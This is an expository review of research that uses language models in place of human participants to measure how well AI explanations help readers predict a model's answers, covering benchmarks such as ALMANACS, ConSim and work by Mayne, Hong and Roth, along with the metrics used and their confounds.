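A bank that wants to compare ten ways of explaining its loan model may need a new group of people for each one. Many researchers now use a language model in place of human participants. It reads what a participant would have read, predicts what the system will do with a new input, and gets a point for each correct prediction. Papers call the language model a simulator, a judge or a predictor.

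The main attraction of language models is that they can make far more predictions than human participants. Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 predictions from 32 students. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) collected about 400,000 pairs of predictions from five language models, one with an explanation and one without, which is enough to detect even very small gains. A language model also doesn't remember its earlier predictions, so it avoids the practice effects that affect human studies.

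A study that uses five language models as predictors has only five readers, however many questions they answer. If language models read explanations differently from people, collecting more predictions from them won't reduce the difference.

### From trained annotators to automatic benchmarks

The method grew out of a test with human participants. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked whether a language model's explanation of one answer lets people predict its answers to related questions. For example, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich was hard to get in Casablanca, because pork is not commonly eaten in Morocco. Readers would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly was not hard to find.

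Chen and colleagues scored explanations on precision (how often readers were right when they made a prediction) and on generality. Generality is one minus the average similarity between the follow-up questions the explanation helps with, so an explanation that covers all meat scores higher than one that covers only pork.

This was expensive to do with people because each explanation needed six to ten follow-up questions, and each question needed three annotators, who first had to pass an exam. The researchers therefore checked whether a language model could replace the annotators. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

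| Task | Two people | GPT-3.5 and a person | GPT-4 and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge questions | 0.504 | 0.339 | 0.486 |
| Choosing the better of two replies | 0.265 | 0.058 | 0.296 |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. On the second task people hardly agreed with each other, so matching their level of agreement shows little, yet the researchers went on to use GPT-4 alone for that task. Unlike ordinary readers, the annotators were trained and instructed to decide whether the explanation logically implied an answer, and to leave the question out if it didn't. GPT-4's agreement with them is therefore weaker evidence that it would match a loan officer's guess.

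On the general-knowledge questions, precision was between 77% and 84%. The test did not include predictions made without explanations, so it is unclear how much the explanations contributed. Precision had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with how plausible people found an explanation, so training models to give reasons that people approve of may not make their behaviour easier to predict.

The *ALMANACS* benchmark (2023) replaced human participants with a language model and added the missing comparison with predictions made without an explanation. The model predicted the behaviour of two small language models with the help of four kinds of explanation. Averaged over all topics, none of the four improved its predictions. The paper still calls human evaluation the gold standard.

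Yes-or-no questions are easy to score, but most of what language models write is longer. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the test to news summaries and medical suggestions in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*. They split each explanation into separate points and counted how many appeared in the model's next output. In the human evaluation, 81–89% of the points appeared for summaries and 51–59% for medical suggestions.

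The summary result may be weak evidence about the explanations. One of them was that a summary should include the key event, which any reader would expect anyway, and again there was no group without explanations. The medical result has a different weakness, because checking a language model against people at one step does not validate the other steps it performs. GPT-4 Turbo agreed fairly well with the human annotators on whether a point appeared in a text (an average kappa of 0.65, against 0.74 between people), but it had earlier split only 57% of the medical explanations correctly, and only 52 of its 90 medical follow-up cases were usable.

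### Normalised simulatability gain

Mayne and colleagues built the largest of these benchmarks. They argue that older tests of whether a model explains itself honestly rely on tricks that newer models no longer fall for. Their own measure starts from the simulatability gain and divides it by the most that accuracy could have risen:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

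If a predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the normalised gain is (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, meaning the explanations removed 30% of the errors. A rise from 90% to 99% is also nine percentage points, but gives a normalised gain of 0.90, so small changes in accuracy have a large effect on the normalised gain when the starting accuracy is high.

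The researchers tested 18 models from five families, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered seven sets of yes-or-no questions and explained its answers. Six sets were about people described by a few facts, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon resign. The seventh consisted of moral dilemmas for a self-driving car. For each set, the researchers took 1,000 pairs of cases. In the six sets about people, the second case was a real one that differed from the first in at most two facts. Five predictors then saw the first case and the model's answer, with or without its explanation, and predicted the model's answer to the second case.

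Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (a normalised gain of 11% to 37%). The smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, had the lowest gain, but size made no clear difference among the leading commercial models. The explanations written for users, at about 135 words, helped the predictors more than the 722 words of reasoning that the Qwen models produced before answering.

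Even a perfect explanation could not have brought the gain to 100%, because models sometimes answer the same question differently when asked again. Mayne and colleagues estimated the highest possible gain for two models by asking them the same questions repeatedly. It was 78% for Qwen 3 32B, whose actual gain was 36%, and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, whose actual gain was 35%. Most of the shortfall from 100% therefore had another cause.

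The average gain also hides large differences between topics. The gain was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for the moral dilemmas, where explanations from every Gemma model made predictions worse. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car drive on and kill four men instead of swerving into four women. It explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

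Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. This happened in about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. The name is a little too strong, because the count includes cases the predictors would also have gotten wrong without the explanation.

### How much of the gain comes from the model's own account

An explanation might help only because it contains a sensible reason for the answer, regardless of its source. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer.

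| Model family | Gain with its own explanations | Gain with another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations did better than an outsider's in every family, and the researchers infer that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. The evidence for this is good, but the effect is small, since an outsider's explanations produced between 88% and 95% of the same gain. The predictors therefore mostly learned how a language model might reason about such a case, rather than how this particular model did.

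Some of the gain came from correcting a bad habit of the predictors. They often expected the model to change its answer when it didn't:

| Predictor | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Wrongly expected a change, without | Wrongly expected a change, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 38.8% | 20.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 35.4% | 18.2% |
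| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 29.9% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 21.0% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 17.2% | 11.8% |

The two predictors that were least prone to this mistake gained only about five points, less than half as much as the others, so the gain depends partly on the reader. People may not make this mistake at all, and many of the 28 people in Hong and Roth's study tended instead to assume that the answer would stay the same. It would help to report the score a predictor would get by always expecting the answer to stay the same.

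### Predictors that ignore the explanation

A language model asked to predict a classifier's output can ignore the explanation and classify the input itself. Poché and colleagues found strong signs of this when they repeated and extended *ConSim* (2025), a benchmark in which language models predict the outputs of text classifiers. *ConSim* tests explanations made of concepts, which are lists of words that summarise patterns in the classifier's internal activity. Poché and colleagues added feature attributions and written reasons, and used four predictors.

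Explanations slightly improved the predictions of three of the predictors but worsened those of the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B. On one set of film reviews, the predictions matched the reviews' true labels nearly 100% of the time, with or without explanations. The predictors were judging the reviews and paying little attention to the classifier.

The quality of an explanation sometimes made no difference to the score. In a task with short biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method associated dentists with "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth". Another presented "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as evidence against the person being a dentist. Both methods had an average score of 0.712. Telling the predictor that its job was to imitate the classifier generally lowered the scores.

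*ConSim* tries to block this shortcut by replacing the class names with code names. But any explanation that reveals what the code names mean then scores well, so a dummy explanation that did only that beat all the genuine concept explanations. Removing the class names from the explanations would not fix the problem, because "scalpel" identifies the class almost as well as "surgeon".

Poché and colleagues make five recommendations:

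- Include extra cases that the classifier gets wrong, because they show what is peculiar to it.
- Include a dummy explanation that only leaks the labels, and check that real explanations beat it.
- Use several predictors, report each one's results separately and prefer more capable models.
- Repeat the test often enough for stable results, and report the size of each effect as well as its significance.
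- Choose new or difficult tasks that the predictor cannot solve from general knowledge.

Poché and colleagues' own data give some support to the last recommendation, since the clearest gains came from a task with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance. Mayne and colleagues may have found larger effects for a similar reason. A few facts about a patient do not settle whether the patient has heart disease, so a predictor has more reason to consult the explanation. But Poché and colleagues used only predictors with up to 15 billion parameters (the learned settings inside a model), and did not let them reason before answering. Larger models might make better use of explanations, or they might be even better at doing the classifier's job without them.

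### The same task for people and language models

These gains don't show what a person would have learned. Hong and Roth come closest to showing this, because they gave people and language models the same kind of prediction task. Three language models answered yes-or-no questions that need some general knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and explained their answers. The predictors saw a question and its answer, then predicted the answer to a follow-up question, first without the explanation and later with it. The weaker model predictor was GPT-3.5 Turbo and the stronger was GPT-4.1.

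Explanations raised accuracy by about 0.30 on average for the weaker predictor and 0.15 for the stronger one. The 28 human participants, who saw only GPT-4's explanations, improved by 0.02, from 0.614 to 0.634. If their roughly 700 answers in each round were independent, the 95% interval for this change would run from a loss of about 0.03 to a gain of about 0.07, so the explanations may not have helped them.

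This comparison exaggerates the difference, because only the language models could decline to answer. Hong and Roth counted declined questions as wrong. Without explanations, the weaker predictor declined almost half of the questions about GPT-4, so it could raise its score a lot just by answering more of them. A fairer comparison gives the language models half a point for each question they declined, as if they had tossed a coin. The table does this with the published averages for GPT-4's explanations.

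| | Without explanations | With explanations | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker predictor, declined counts as wrong | 44.2% | 74.3% | 30 |
| Weaker predictor, declined counts as a coin toss | 67.6% | 82.3% | 15 |
| Stronger predictor, declined counts as wrong | 55.0% | 72.3% | 17 |
| Stronger predictor, declined counts as a coin toss | 72.4% | 81.2% | 9 |
| People, who had to answer | 61.4% | 63.4% | 2 |

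The correction halves the language models' gains, but they are still well above the human gain. The language models answered many more questions than the people did, so the rows do not cover exactly the same items.

People's confidence rose much more than their accuracy. On a scale from 1 to 5, confidence went from 3.21 without explanations to 4.38 with them. Some of the increase may come from seeing each question a second time, because everyone answered without explanations first. Even so, a benchmark that uses only language models would have shown the gain in accuracy but missed the rise in confidence, which may be the explanations' largest effect on people.

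The language models and people often gave different answers. The weaker model agreed with people on about 60% of items, both with and without explanations, and the stronger one on about 57%. Random answers would agree 50% of the time. The more capable model was, if anything, the worse substitute for people, which doesn't fit well with the advice to prefer more capable predictors. That advice makes sense for finding out what an explanation contains, but a model that reads better than people do is a poor substitute for them.

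Participants also wrote down how they had made each prediction. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that applied directly to the follow-up question, but not when the follow-up changed a condition they had not mentioned. Sometimes a convincing detail in an explanation led someone to abandon a correct prediction. One participant, for example, reasoned that the explanation had compared mail carriers to more dangerous jobs, so the model would also call police officers' work dangerous.

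### Results depend on the follow-up questions

Hong and Roth made seven sets of follow-up questions. Language models wrote three of them freely, and the other four each used one kind of edit, such as adding background facts or changing "all" to "some". Declined questions count as wrong in the predictors' gains shown in the table.

| How the follow-up was made | Model's answer changed | People without explanations | People with explanations | Weaker predictor's gain | Stronger predictor's gain |
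|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 50% | 56% | 54% | 30 | 20 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 53% | 46% | 47% | 32 | 17 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 52% | 58% | 58% | 34 | 19 |
| Adding an "if" that reverses an assumption | 53% | 36% | 40% | 30 | 22 |
| Adding background facts | 35% | 76% | 82% | 22 | 1 |
| Swapping a key word for a related one | 40% | 76% | 80% | 35 | 20 |
| Changing a word such as "all" or "always" | 40% | 82% | 84% | 28 | 22 |

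A human study that used only the questions written by language models would have found no benefit from explanations, while one that used only the four kinds of edit would have found a gain of four points. With 100 questions per row, the differences between people's gains could be due to chance, but the differences in difficulty are too large to be. People did well where the model usually kept its answer and badly where it changed its answer about half the time.

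People improved most on follow-up questions that added background facts, while both language models improved least on them. The stronger model already answered about 96% of these questions without an explanation, so it could not improve by declining fewer of them, and it barely improved overall on this kind of question. A researcher who used language models to choose the most informative kind of question would have rejected the kind on which people improved most.

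In a later paper, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth used only language models as readers, and one of their findings changed with the task. In the first study, reasoning written before the answer was about as useful as a justification written afterwards. In the second, three small models answered questions about a passage, and the follow-up was another question about the same passage. Reasoning raised accuracy by 18 to 24 points, and justifications raised it by 3 to 4.

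Much of this advantage probably came from information about the passage, because Llama 3's reasoning raised its own accuracy by 24.0 points and also raised the other two models' accuracy by 18.2 points on average. The reasoning could also reveal the answer. In one published example, the reasoning included the fact that the passage never mentions an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the follow-up question was when that office was founded.

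Hong and Roth also tried a different kind of automatic reader, a small model that was trained on the explanations rather than shown them during the test. The two kinds of reader gave similar rankings for reasoning written beforehand, but their rankings were weakly related or even opposite for feature attributions put into words. If two automatic tests rank the same explanations differently, at least one would mislead a researcher who wants to know how people would do.

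### What a benchmark score is evidence of

A gain in one of these benchmarks shows that an explanation contains information a language model can use to predict the system. To show that the information is about this system, a benchmark also has to rule out leaked answers and general help with the task, for example by using explanations from other models as a comparison. Even then, the score shows only that the information is available, and people often don't use available information. Unlike a language model, they may skip words, get bored or forget the first half of a long text. The model may also use patterns that no person would notice.

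A failure is harder to interpret, because when an explanation doesn't help a capable predictor, the explanation may contain nothing useful or the predictor may have solved the task by itself. Either could account for the disappointing results of *ALMANACS*, which also explained much weaker models than those Mayne and colleagues tested. A predictor that reads only text would need written descriptions of saliency maps and videos of agents, so the test would partly measure the quality of those descriptions.

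Language models are therefore most useful before a study with people. They can find leaked answers, remove explanations that contain no information and show which test questions are too easy. A bank with ten candidate explanations might use the models to choose three for its loan officers to try. This screening carries some risk, because the models may reject an explanation that people would have found helpful.

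Researchers could test directly whether language models can be trusted with that choice. A convincing test would give the same eight or ten kinds of explanation to people and to language models, and check whether the kinds that help one group most also help the other. High agreement on individual answers would not be enough. If a predictor and a person give the same answer to 90 questions out of 100, they still differ on ten, which is more than the two extra questions that Hong and Roth's participants answered correctly because of explanations. *ConSim* found that different predictors rank explanations in the same order, but this is not enough either, because the predictors may share the same shortcuts.
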